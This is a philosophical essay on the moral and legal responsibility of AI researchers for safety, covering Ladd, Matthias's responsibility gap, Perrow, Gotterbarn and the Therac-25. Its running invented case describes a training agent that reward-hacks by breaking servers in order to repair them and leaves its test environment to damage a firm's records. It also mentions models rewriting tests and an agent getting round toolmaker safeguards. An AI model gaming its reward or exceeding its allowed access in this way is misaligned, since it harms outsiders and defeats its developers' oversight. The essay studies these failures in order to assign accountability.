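# The responsibility of AI researchers for the safety of their systems: duties of care and liability to blame

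## Two senses of responsibility

The responsibility of AI researchers for safety is a topic in computer ethics, the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people build and use computer systems, and it overlaps with the law of negligence. It concerns what the people who design, train and test AI systems owe to the public while they work, and what they have to answer for if a system hurts someone. Philosophers were already asking this about ordinary software in the 1980s. Machine learning makes the questions harder because a system's behaviour now comes from a training process that developers set up, instead of from code they write line by line.

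An invented case helps to keep the questions apart. A company is training an agent, an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a terminal to carry out a task over many steps. The agent's task is to repair faulty servers. A researcher writes the reward, the scoring rule that training pushes the agent to do well on. The agent gets one point for each machine that its log shows going from broken to working. A colleague builds the test environment, a set of practice servers that should have no connection to the outside world, but leaves a route to the internet open so that the agent can download software. A manager with a deadline approves the run without asking anyone about the network. Some days in, the agent is earning points by breaking machines and then repairing them. It uses the open route to reach a small accounting firm's server, breaks it, and fails to repair it. The firm loses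 a month of its clients' records.

It is fairly easy to say what each person should have done. The researcher should have checked whether the agent could earn points by sabotage. The colleague should have closed that route, or at least told the others about it, and the manager should have asked before she signed.

It is harder to say who is to blame, because each of the three has an excuse with some merit. The researcher can point out that her bad reward would have harmed no outsider in a sealed environment. The colleague can reply that an open route does no damage until something goes through it, and that nobody told him the system was rewarded for breaking things. The manager relied on two competent people.

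The two questions can also have different answers if the facts change slightly. If the accounting firm had switched its server off that week, there would be no damage for anyone to answer for, but all three people would still have neglected the same duties. If the researcher had instead tested her reward thoroughly and fixed the flaw, the agent might have exploited another that even a careful tester would have missed. She would then have done what she was obliged to do, but the firm's records would still be gone.

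### Ladd's distinction

The philosopher John Ladd gave the two questions their names in "Computers and Moral Responsibility", a book chapter from the late 1980s. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he argued that computer technology raises new kinds of ethical problems, and that philosophers would have to restructure their categories to deal with them.

Negative responsibility is responsibility understood as blame or liability for a harm. The word "negative" fits because much of the inquiry is about exemptions. In *Informatics and Professional Responsibility*, the computer scientist Donald Gotterbarn (2001) reports the idea that an exemption from blame removes moral responsibility and an exemption from liability removes legal responsibility. Positive responsibility is the duty to care for the consequences of one's work and to act to prevent harm. Gotterbarn later based an account of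 computing professionals' obligations on it.

Several people can hold positive responsibility for the same thing. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* quotes Ladd's view that one person's responsibility does not cancel another's, and that responsibility is more commonly "indirect and remote" than direct. So the researcher's duty to check her reward does not reduce her colleague's duty to seal the environment. With negative responsibility, on Gotterbarn's account, people look for a single culprit, and once they have one, they excuse everyone else. This often happens after an accident, but it doesn't seem essential to blame, since courts can find several defendants liable for one injury and people blame whole committees.

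Positive and negative responsibility can each concern the past or the future. Gotterbarn and Wolf (2024), in *Closing the AI Responsibility Gap with the Code of Ethics*, come close to separating them by time when they describe negative responsibility as something people assign after the fact. But as Gotterbarn's earlier paper makes clear, positive responsibility also concerns the past whenever someone identifies an obligation that went unmet. An engineer who reviews the accounting firm's loss and writes "nobody owned the check on network access" is identifying a neglected duty, and she may have no interest in punishing anyone. A company lawyer who drafts a disclaimer before a product's release is planning for liability, or negative responsibility, for a harm that has not happened yet.

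In moral philosophy, "negative responsibility" can also mean responsibility for what one fails to prevent, as in Bernard Williams's half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism For and Against*. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) stresses that this includes things other people do. Williams thought this doctrine asks too much of people. Confusingly, it is closer to Ladd's positive sense of responsibility than to his negative one.

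Bittner and Hornecker (2002), in *Responsibility and the Work of IT-Professionals*, follow the philosopher Kurt Bayertz in tracing the two questions about responsibility to industrialisation. Steam boilers exploded, factories divided work among more and more people, and the classical question of who was responsible for the damage often had no good answer. People also began to ask who was obliged to carry out which tasks. Bittner and Hornecker give two conditions for owing care in this second sense. A person must have some causal influence over the matter, and she must stand in some relation to it that makes it hers to look after. That relation can come from an instruction, her own commitment, or the particular value of what is at stake.

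The reward in the server case clearly meets both conditions for the researcher who wrote it. The network route is less clear. She had some influence over it because she could have asked about it, but nobody had assigned it to her. She had a duty to strangers to ask about the network if their safety is enough by itself to create the relation, but not if only instructions and commitments count. Much of the disagreement about researchers' duties is about cases like this one.

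### Causal, role, moral and legal responsibility

People confuse these two senses of "responsible" with others. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the most general sense. A person has it if she was a cause of the event, even if she was not the only or main cause. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether her contribution was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without her contribution. In the server case, the set includes a reward for breaking machines, an open route, and an approval. If any one of these had been missing, the accounting firm would have kept its records. The three people and the agent are therefore all causes.

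Role-responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that attach to a position, which is what people usually mean by someone's "responsibilities". Porter and colleagues also propose criteria for whether a role is reasonable to give somebody. Its description should be clear, it should suit the context, the person should be able to carry it out with the support she has, and it should not conflict with her other duties. Their example of a conflict is an engineer who can meet a delivery date only by neglecting her duty to make the product acceptably safe. If nobody specified who was in charge of network access, the role of the colleague who built the test environment was not clear enough, and some of the fault lies with whoever defined that role.

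Moral responsibility has two layers in this scheme. An event is attributable to a person if she was its author, and she is accountable for it if she is open to blame or some other moral sanction. Legal responsibility means being liable to a legal sanction, and it doesn't always coincide with moral responsibility. The law might require the company to pay for the lost records even if no individual deserves blame, and the manager might deserve blame for a hurried approval that broke no law.

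Porter and colleagues allow that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but they deny that it can have duties or be liable to anything, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Most philosophers agree that present systems are not morally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) describes a partial dissent by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who propose treating artificial agents as accountable but not responsible, and correcting them much as owners correct a badly behaved dog. Critics answer that this distracts from the people who build and deploy the systems. Correcting the server agent would also leave open the responsibility of the three people who set it going.

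Ladd's terms fit this scheme loosely. Positive responsibility includes the duties of a role, though it can extend beyond the job description. Negative responsibility covers moral accountability and legal liability. Causing harm does not by itself fall under either, and people often mistakenly infer "she is to blame" from "her code caused it".

### When blame is fair

According to the Stanford entry, most philosophical accounts share three conditions for blaming someone. The person must have helped cause the outcome and had some control over it. They must also have been able to know and consider what their actions might lead to, and they must have been free to act otherwise.

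AI development makes all three conditions harder to meet. Causal contribution is hard to trace because so many people contribute to each system. Knowledge is limited because training can produce behaviour that nobody specified or expected. Freedom is limited because most researchers are employees, who may be able to object to a decision but not change it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias has argued that when people cannot control or predict a learning system, there may be no human whom anyone could fairly blame. He called this the responsibility gap.

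Causal contribution is harder to judge when many people each contributed a part to a harmful outcome. The difficulty of saying who is responsible in such cases is called the problem of many hands. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The failings included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up when hospitals reported accidents. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the case, found it hard to blame any single person, because any one of these failings might not have been fatal without the others.

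Another difficulty is that the person at fault tends not to be the immediate cause of the harm, a point the older Stanford entry attributes to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. For example, a designer makes a careless choice, and a user who did nothing careless presses the button. In the server case, nobody pressed anything at the crucial moment, so the people at fault were one step further from the damage.

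Many of the people involved with the Therac-25 could have acted differently, as the newer Stanford entry points out, so none of this means that nobody was responsible. The difficulty is in identifying the person who should answer for the result. The three conditions are also conditions for *blame*. A researcher who could not have known that her reward function reinforced sabotage has an excuse, but she may still have had a duty to find out, and the strength of her excuse depends on how hard she tried.

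### How a frontier model is made, and who decides what

AI researchers do very different jobs, so they differ in how much control, knowledge and freedom they have. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies build them in roughly four stages, which can overlap and repeat.

In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Each time it predicts badly, the training program slightly adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers. Researchers design the network and decide what goes into the collection and what to filter out, such as instructions for making weapons. Executives decide how much computing power to pay for. The resulting network contains a great deal of knowledge, but it mostly continues text and does not reliably follow instructions.

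Developers usually train a language model to follow instructions by showing it examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a reward grades each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grades can come from human raters, a second model that imitates them, or an automatic check, such as whether software passes its tests. Developers do much of the training of agents this way. Porter and colleagues note that a language model with access to tools can pursue complex goals over long periods on its own, and reinforcement learning can make it better at this. One researcher may write the reward while others build the training environments and another team supplies the tools.

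This also causes reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure it is trained or tested on by means its developers did not intend. A coding model meant to repair a faulty program may instead rewrite the tests so that the program passes. Similarly, the server agent broke machines and then repaired them because its reward counted repairs, whereas the researcher wanted working servers. Neither case requires malice in the system or a bug in the ordinary sense, since the scoring rule works as written.

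During evaluation, staff and sometimes outsiders test the trained model. They measure what it can do, whether it will help with dangerous requests, and how it behaves when it has a chance to cheat. Evaluators choose the tests and decide how hard to push for bad behaviour, and if they don't push hard, they will find little. They can recommend more training or a delay, but someone more senior usually decides.

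In deployment, the company puts the model to use, often among its own staff before any customers. Engineers decide which tools the model can use, what filters to put around it and what records to keep of its actions. Executives decide when to deploy it and who gets access. The server agent did its damage earlier, during training, so the company could not blame a customer for misusing it.

For the purposes of safety, an AI researcher is anyone whose technical decisions at one of these stages shape how a system behaves or what it can affect. That includes the person who wrote the reward, the colleague who built the environment, and people who select training data or design evaluations. The manager who approved the run had a different kind of authority, although in a small team one person may have both kinds. Job titles are a poor guide, since one company's "research scientist" may do the same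 work as another's "engineer".

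## The view that complexity and unpredictability excuse engineers

In the server case, nobody told the agent to break anything. The researcher wrote a rule for awarding points, and breaking machines turned out to be a good way to earn them. On one view this excuses her, because the harmful behaviour was not hers. The best-known argument for this view is in Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which applies it to office lifts, pet robots and vehicles on Mars.

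### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. Whoever sells one also supplies an account, in a manual or through common understanding, of how it behaves in normal use. This gives the user control, and therefore responsibility. Someone who burns her house down with a candle is responsible, since everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody is at fault. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with a twenty-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole, the technician is not to blame and society bears the loss.

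Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to avoid similar ground later, but it still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command. The programmer can reply that her algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle was acting on experience it gathered after it reached Mars. Matthias gives similar examples of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting, and of a robot pet that learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child.

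The argument behind these stories is roughly this:

1. It is fair to blame a person for what a machine does only if she had control over it, which means that she could predict what it would do and could have chosen differently.
2. Training and environment fix the behaviour of a learning system. The programmer's instructions do not.
3. A person who does not fix a system's behaviour through instructions lacks the control that blame requires.
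4. So it is not fair to blame the makers of a learning system for what it does.

Users are no better placed, because no manual can describe behaviour that keeps changing. That leaves nobody, which is the responsibility gap.

Premise 1 is close to the conditions for blame that most philosophers accept, and premise 2 is a fair summary of machine learning, although it leaves out how much engineers decide about the training. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Matthias supports with a short history of programming. Someone who writes a conventional program can inspect every line, so any error is hers. With a neural network, what the system has learned is stored in a large table of numbers that she cannot interpret directly, so she has to infer it from tests. In the form of reinforcement learning Matthias describes, the system keeps learning by trial and error while it is working, so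 its maker has to permit errors if she wants it to learn. An agent may also do damage where she can't see it. Matthias thinks the programmer gradually changes from a coder into a creator of "software organisms".

A person can control something without directing everything it does. A farmer who burns stubble cannot steer each flame, but she can pick a still day, cut a firebreak and keep water nearby. If she does none of this and her neighbour's barn burns down, she is not excused because she did not choose where the fire spread. Engineers have something like this control over a learning system, since they choose the reward, the data, the training environment and when to stop training.

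Matthias accepts that makers can predict such systems statistically, but he argues in a footnote that this does not help with responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance guarantees nothing about a particular lift. This dismissal seems too quick. A carmaker who knows that three in a hundred of her brakes will fail would still be to blame for selling them, even though she cannot say which three.

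The argument also fits some present systems better than others. Matthias's lift keeps learning after it is sold, so no test before the sale could cover what it later becomes. Developers of frontier models do most of the training before release, so they have time to test a system that will change little afterwards. But an agent with a browser and a terminal can do far more things in far more settings than a lift can, so even a fixed model will meet situations nobody tested. The server agent is probably the closest match to Matthias's example, because it did its damage while it was still learning.

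### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) supports the excuse in a different way and does not depend on machines that learn. Perrow studied nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and ships, and identified two properties that make a system prone to disaster. One is interactive complexity, in which the parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, in which each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. In a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they happen often.

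Perrow's leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. A relief valve then stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had shut. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water. Perrow objected to blaming them, since they had acted sensibly on what their instruments showed.

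The server case has the same structure on a small scale, since the reward and the open route caused harm only in combination. The coupling was also tight, because no person stood between the agent and the internet.

On Perrow's theory, a disaster need not come from a single culpable error, but it can still involve several. Someone at Three Mile Island left those valves closed. Engineers also have some say in how complex and how tightly coupled a system is. The colleague who built the test environment could have made the agent wait for a person's approval before it contacted any outside machine, which would have made the system somewhat less tightly coupled. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power because he judged that its potential for catastrophe outweighed its benefits. He did not conclude that nobody was responsible for normal accidents, and his recommendation shifts the question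 of responsibility from the operators in the control room to the people who decide to build such plants.

### Backdated accountability

Matthias's argument depends on makers lacking control over learning systems in general. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, rely on a much narrower case from penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find its weak points. Suppose someone builds an agent for this work that runs on a language model, and gives it the best safeguards available so that it leaves other people's systems alone. Later the customer swaps in a newer model, or the provider upgrades the old one. The toolmaker's own code has not changed, but the new model can get round her safeguards, and the agent can now go beyond the work she built it for. Happe and colleagues also assume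 that, with the knowledge and techniques available when she built the tool, she could not reasonably have anticipated either the new ability or the way round the safeguards.

They argue that holding the toolmaker responsible afterwards can amount to backdating accountability to a time when she lacked both the knowledge and the power that blame requires. They raise this as a difficulty for theories that assign responsibility by causal contribution, such as Luciano Floridi's account of distributed responsibility. They conclude only that the grounds for blaming her are weaker. She still helped to cause the harm, and she may still have duties that come with her role.

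This is hard to dispute given the assumption, but it is less clear how often the assumption holds. A toolmaker who lets customers replace the model knows that they will choose a stronger one, and that she tested her safeguards only against the old one. She can't foresee exactly how the safeguards will fail, but she can foresee that they might. If she made the tool refuse any model she had not tested, or at least warned customers to test it again after a change, she has a good excuse. Otherwise, she can truthfully say that nobody could have predicted how the safeguards would fail, but this does not explain why she took no precautions.

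The excuse also ends once the engineer learns that a new model can get past her safeguards. Any blame for selling the tool unchanged after that would not extend to her earlier sales.

### Denying the gap and dividing it

Daniel Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, thinks Matthias's responsibility gap does not exist. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning. If people can trace the harm to a human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame either, then the demand for someone to blame was a mistake, so there is still no gap.

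Tigard's argument changes less than its title suggests. He and Matthias agree that engineers are not to blame when nobody can trace the harm to a human being, and disagree only about whether this should trouble anyone. When people can trace the harm, Matthias is wrong, but Tigard's reasoning provides no way to identify those cases. Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor who can save only one of two patients has no fully satisfactory option, and handing the choice to a machine may spare her some of the burden, provided that people accept a gap in responsibility for the result. He limits the claim to some choices and some machines. His argument concerns the value of gaps, so it doesn't help an engineer show that she lacked control.

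Tigard also claims, in the abstract of *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. *Find the Gap*, a later paper, agrees and uses this flexibility against Matthias's first premise. People routinely lack full knowledge and control, and if that were enough to cancel responsibility, they could hardly hold each other responsible for anything. For example, a driver who falls asleep has no control over the crash, but most people would still ask why she was driving when she was so tired. *Find the Gap* also criticises Tigard for not explaining what justifies such flexible practices, and proposes that they are justifiable because they help to make people into responsible agents. On that account, it might be right to blame an engineer who lacked full control so that she and others learn what to check, though this is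 hard on her if she could not have done better.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) accept that there is a problem but divide it into four. A culpability gap exists when everyone who contributed to a harm has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic system and can't tell her patient how it reached its answer. A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a government agency because contractors and data analysts make the real decisions. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Active responsibility is close to what Ladd called positive responsibility.

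Matthias's argument concerns only culpability. Even if it fully excused the researcher for the attack on the accounting firm, she could still explain to the firm what her reward counted and why she chose it, and the firm could reasonably expect her to. Her duty to check the reward would also remain, and if she knew that she could not predict the agent, she had reason to test it more thoroughly and contain it better.

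Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the culpability gap is older than learning machines, since companies and bureaucracies already produced such gaps through the problem of many hands. They think AI makes this worse, because individuals are less likely to meet the usual conditions for blame when systems are opaque. They call Matthias's position "fatalism" because he treats the problem as new and intractable, when better design might reduce it.

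### The choice to release

Even if nobody could predict what a system would do, its makers often knew this and went ahead anyway, and that decision was under their control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the examples of a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians, and a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. In both cases, the unpredictability that Matthias treats as an excuse is part of the reason the person is at fault.

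Matthias anticipated some of this. He allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers, but he calls that "a different point" from responsibility for what a particular lift did. Blame for taking a risk does differ from blame for exactly what happened, but the difference often matters little. A drunk driver did not foresee hitting a particular cyclist, but she is to blame for it, because collisions are the reason not to drive drunk. The difference matters more when the harm is of a kind unrelated to the risk she took.

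Matthias's other answer is that society may have no safer choice. He thinks that some tasks, such as exploring planets and diagnosing disease, are too complicated for simple programs that people can verify, and that most citizens would not accept leaving them undone. He describes a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its makers tuned it to raise false alarms rather than miss tumours, because a missed cancer is worse. Matthias thinks that when the system frightens a healthy patient, the programmer has done the best she could, and society as a whole has decided to accept the risk for the sake of the benefits.

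This argument is persuasive for the cancer system but less so for the lift, since a lift that does not learn would only make people wait somewhat longer. In the server case, a manager with a deadline made the decision, which hardly counts as a decision by society. The accounting firm had no part in that decision and nothing to gain from it.

A defender of the excuse can also object that if releasing anything unpredictable were enough for blame, nobody could sell a new drug without being at fault. Every new drug has some rare side effects that show up only after many thousands of people have taken it. So the reply needs a standard for how much unpredictability is acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss one from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if the builders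 took all reasonable precautions. For AI, Simpson and Müller would keep the tolerated level of failure as low as technically feasible and accept the remaining accidents.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute, because people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care in building AI. They also worry that engineers would end up setting their own standard, and point out that courts have become less willing to let doctors' opinions alone decide what counts as medical negligence. Both objections seem right, but they apply only to one way of setting the standard. They don't refute the defender's point that, to show that releasing a system was wrong, a critic has to say what level of risk would have been acceptable.

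It also matters who made the choice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci concede in a footnote that applying this reasoning to technology developers, who have less power over managerial decisions than the car company's manager does, is more controversial. In the server case the manager approved the run, so the reply applies most clearly to her. But she relied on what the researcher told her. If the researcher let her believe that someone had checked the reward for sabotage when nobody had, the researcher also had a share in the decision to go ahead.

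### Three different excuses

People who say a system was too complex or unpredictable for anyone to be at fault may mean that no one could have foreseen the harm, that no one person caused it, or that no one could have stopped it. The philosopher Trystan Goetze makes a similar division in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Goetze treats lack of foresight, diffuse contributions and lack of control as separate reasons why responsibility is hard to assign. Matthias's argument combines lack of foresight with lack of control. Perrow's theory is mainly about diffuse contributions, and the backdating argument is mainly about foresight.

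"No one could have known" is an excuse only if reasonable checks would have found nothing. In the server case, the researcher knew what the reward counted and her colleague knew about the open route. Neither knew enough alone to predict the attack, but they might have predicted it if they had talked, so it is doubtful that no one could have known. The excuse also weakens as a field gains experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the case of a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control when it spread much faster than he expected. Such programs were fairly new then, so it was at least debatable whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept the excuse now. A developer who says she never imagined an agent leaving its test environment is in a similar position after the incidents of 2026.

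The claim that "no one person did it" can be true even of perfectly predictable systems, and it is the weakest excuse of the three. The Stanford entry gives the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which investigators traced to a combination of design errors, human errors, poor training and the culture of the organisations involved. Such a combination makes the blame hard to divide, but if three people each skip a check, each is still to blame for skipping it. The claim excuses everyone only if each contribution was innocent on its own and nobody was responsible for checking how the contributions fitted together. Even then, someone may be at fault for not giving anybody that job.

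Whether anyone could have stopped the attack depends on when. Once the agent was inside the accounting firm's server, perhaps nobody could have acted fast enough, but a week earlier any of the three people could have prevented the attack. Being unable to stop a harm is also a different excuse from not knowing about it. A researcher who foresees the harm, reports it and is overruled by her manager can't say that she didn't know, but she can say that she had no power to stop it, which her manager can't. The claim that no one could have stopped the attack excuses everyone only if it was true at every stage, including when someone decided to start the run.

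## The view that professionals owe active care for safety

In his 2001 paper, Gotterbarn rejects excuses of this kind and argues that programmers make them because they misunderstand what responsibility is. He thinks the misunderstanding does harm even before anything goes wrong, since people who don't think they are responsible have less reason to be careful. He traces the excuses to the mistaken beliefs that computing is ethically neutral and that responsibility means legal blame, as in a malpractice suit.

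### Puzzles and malpractice suits

Gotterbarn thinks the belief in neutrality comes partly from how universities teach programming. Students are given exercises, such as finding the least common multiple of a set of numbers, and succeed if they solve them exactly as set. Nothing else depends on the answer. He compares this to doing a crossword. Graduates then treat a client's specification as another puzzle and forget that somebody will use the result.

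His best example is a programmer who wrote software to move a large X-ray device up and down a pole above a table. The software accurately moved the device to various fixed heights, the lowest being the table top. After taking an X-ray, a technician told the patient to get off the table, then set the device to table-top height. The patient had not heard and was later found crushed to death between the device and the table.

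Gotterbarn calls this a real case, though he cites no source. He suggests that a programmer who had thought about the people around the machine might have required an extra confirmation before it moved to the lowest position. This probably wouldn't have saved the patient, because the technician believed the table was empty and would probably have confirmed. A pressure sensor in the table might have worked better. But the example supports his main point, since a programmer who cares only that the device stops at the right heights won't look for either remedy.

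He also describes a defence contractor that took the same attitude in a lawsuit. The company built a shoulder-held missile launcher that met its specification, which was to destroy a certain kind of helicopter at 1,000 yards with 97% efficiency. But a software error sometimes made the launcher overheat and kill the person holding it. When the government refused to make the final payment, the company sued, arguing that the launcher complied fully with the specification.

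Some AI developers seem to think about their work in a similar way. Developers interviewed for *This is Just a Prototype* (2020), a study of start-up-like companies, felt most responsible for things like finding bugs and meeting project goals. They voiced ethical concerns as the interviews went on, but these concerns did not affect their work. Interviews can't show how common this is.

Gotterbarn illustrates the malpractice error with an invented case about a government accounting system. Jim, a local manager, designs changes that would cut the system's running costs, although he doesn't know how the clerks use it from day to day. Fred's company wins the contract, and Fred asks an engineer, Joanne, to design the screens. Her screens contain every field the requirements mention, but the order doesn't match the clerks' paper forms, so the clerks must switch between several screens to enter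 one form. The clerks complain, and the government goes back to the old, expensive system.

On the malpractice model, people blame Joanne because hers was the last act before the trouble. She replies that Fred should have understood the task better, that Jim should have talked to the clerks, and that getting copies of the forms was not her job. Each person ends up with little of the blame. Gotterbarn finds this paradoxical because the argument starts by identifying several people who each failed to do what they should have done and ends by concluding that none of them is responsible.

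He lists seven excuses that come from tying responsibility to blame. People say that they were not the direct and immediate cause, that acting responsibly would have been against their own interests, or that they work in teams for large organisations and could not have done otherwise. They plead weakness of will, blame the computer, or assume that science is ethically neutral. The last is "microscopic vision", attending so closely to one's own task that one misses everything around it.

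Gotterbarn also lists excuses that are peculiar to software. Programmers call their mistakes "bugs", complain that the client never specified what was really needed, and point out that nobody can prove a program free of errors. As a last resort, they argue that complex systems are bound to fail sooner or later. Gotterbarn objects that this and the other software excuses rest on inaccurate computer science, but he doesn't explain the inaccuracy. The premise about complex systems is true, since large programs almost always contain undiscovered errors. He needs to show that it doesn't excuse programmers, and the Therac-25 case is more useful for this than his own argument.

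### What a professional owes and a plumber does not

Gotterbarn's remedy is Ladd's positive responsibility, which concerns what each person ought to have done and so does not require a single culprit or a direct cause. Joanne should have shown the clerks a draft of her screens. Fred should also have met the clerks, and Gotterbarn holds him more responsible than Joanne because Fred knew that Jim had only a limited understanding of the system.

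He claims that almost any moral theory can support this duty. A follower of John Stuart Mill can base it on the greatest good for the greatest number, and someone who believes in universal duties can base it on those. Even an admirer of Adam Smith can accept it, by arguing that society benefits when individuals do things with good consequences. But people who accept such a general duty for such different reasons will probably disagree about what it requires in a hard case.

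Gotterbarn then adds a second layer. Most occupations have a standard of due care. A plumber, for example, must make sure his work won't injure his customers or anyone else who uses the pipes, but he doesn't have to advise a customer on how a new system might affect her business, her quality of life or the environment. Gotterbarn argues that a computing professional does have to give this kind of advice, because she owes a "higher degree of care" to everyone the product affects, which includes trying to maximise its good effects. So someone had to make sure that the accounting system suited the clerks as well as meeting the contract. Now that the government has dropped the system, the professional has to try to persuade senior managers to bring it back.

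This higher duty comes from membership of a profession, whose members pledge to use their skills for the good of society. Milic-Frayling, writing about generative AI, similarly appeals to a social contract under which a profession that does not regulate itself will lose its autonomy. But many AI researchers have never made such a pledge, and Gotterbarn himself describes computing as only an "emerging" profession. A researcher could accept his whole argument and reply that she owes no more than a plumber does, because she is a practitioner and not a professional.

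Gotterbarn's examples also support less than he wants them to. The plumber's duty already covers the X-ray device and the missile launcher, since both killed people in ordinary use. Only the case of the accounting system, in which nobody was hurt, requires the higher duty.

### How the Therac-25 overdosed six patients

Gotterbarn also applies his view to the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the case from lawsuits, letters and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The machine, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, treated tumours with a beam of electrons or, for deeper tissue, with X-rays. Two earlier models that AECL had helped to build were based on machines that could run without a computer. They kept those machines' hardware interlocks, physical devices that prevent the beam from firing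 if something is out of place. AECL did not duplicate all of these interlocks in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

One programmer wrote that software over several years, starting from code for an older model. He seems to have written very little documentation. AECL mostly tested the machine as a whole and did little testing of the software by itself. Its quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had gone through 2,700 hours of testing, but when they questioned him he explained that he meant hours of use. In a 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors. It still put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number.

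The software ran several tasks at once, and these shared the same memory without a reliable way of keeping them in order, so the machine's behavior could depend on exactly when the operator pressed a key. Programmers call this a race condition. Testers easily miss such errors because they appear only with particular timing. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pointed out that the machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident.

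AECL's response to complaints was at least as bad as the software. In June 1985, a patient in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was not possible. The hospital physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a typical dose was about 200. He asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out, and three days later the company's engineers told him that it could not. Leveson and Turner recount that the patient sued that November, so some AECL administrators must have known about the accident, but the company did not investigate.

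By then the machine had injured someone else, in July 1985 at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario. The display showed "no dose" and the treatment paused. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators normally did, because they were used to frequent malfunctions that did no harm. The machine paused again each time, and after five attempts the patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch mechanism anyway and claimed that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of at least 100,000. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause.

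A hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported another possible overdose in January 1986. AECL replied that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. AECL gave the same answer in March after an overdose in Tyler, Texas, and suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the machine overdosed another patient, and the investigation revealed a software error. AECL worked on corrections, but in January 1987 a different software error caused a second overdose in Yakima. The next month the FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment.

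The previous model, the Therac-20, had the same software error that caused the Tyler overdoses, but it injured nobody because its hardware interlocks stopped the beam. This case is probably the best answer to the excuse from complexity. Leveson and Turner accept that "there is always another software bug", and they conclude that engineers should never design a system in which one software error can be catastrophic. If an engineer knows that her program will contain mistakes she can't find, she has a reason to add a safeguard that protects the patient from them.

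### Did Leveson and Turner let everyone off?

Gotterbarn thinks they did. He reports them as concluding that nobody can assign responsibility for the Therac-25 because so many people were involved. He also objects that they still call the deaths "accidents" after identifying many failures of software engineering. He sides instead with Helen Nissenbaum, who warned that people who stop pursuing blame in complex cases end up accepting mishaps that nobody has to answer for.

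This is a poor reading of their paper. They do write that they aim to help others learn, not to criticise the manufacturer or anyone else. But their warning is against attributing an accident to a single *cause*. They find "human error" unhelpful as an explanation because almost every factor in an accident can be traced to someone's error, and "software error" nearly as useless because the only ways to prevent it entirely would be to write perfect software or use none. All of this is compatible with someone having neglected a duty.

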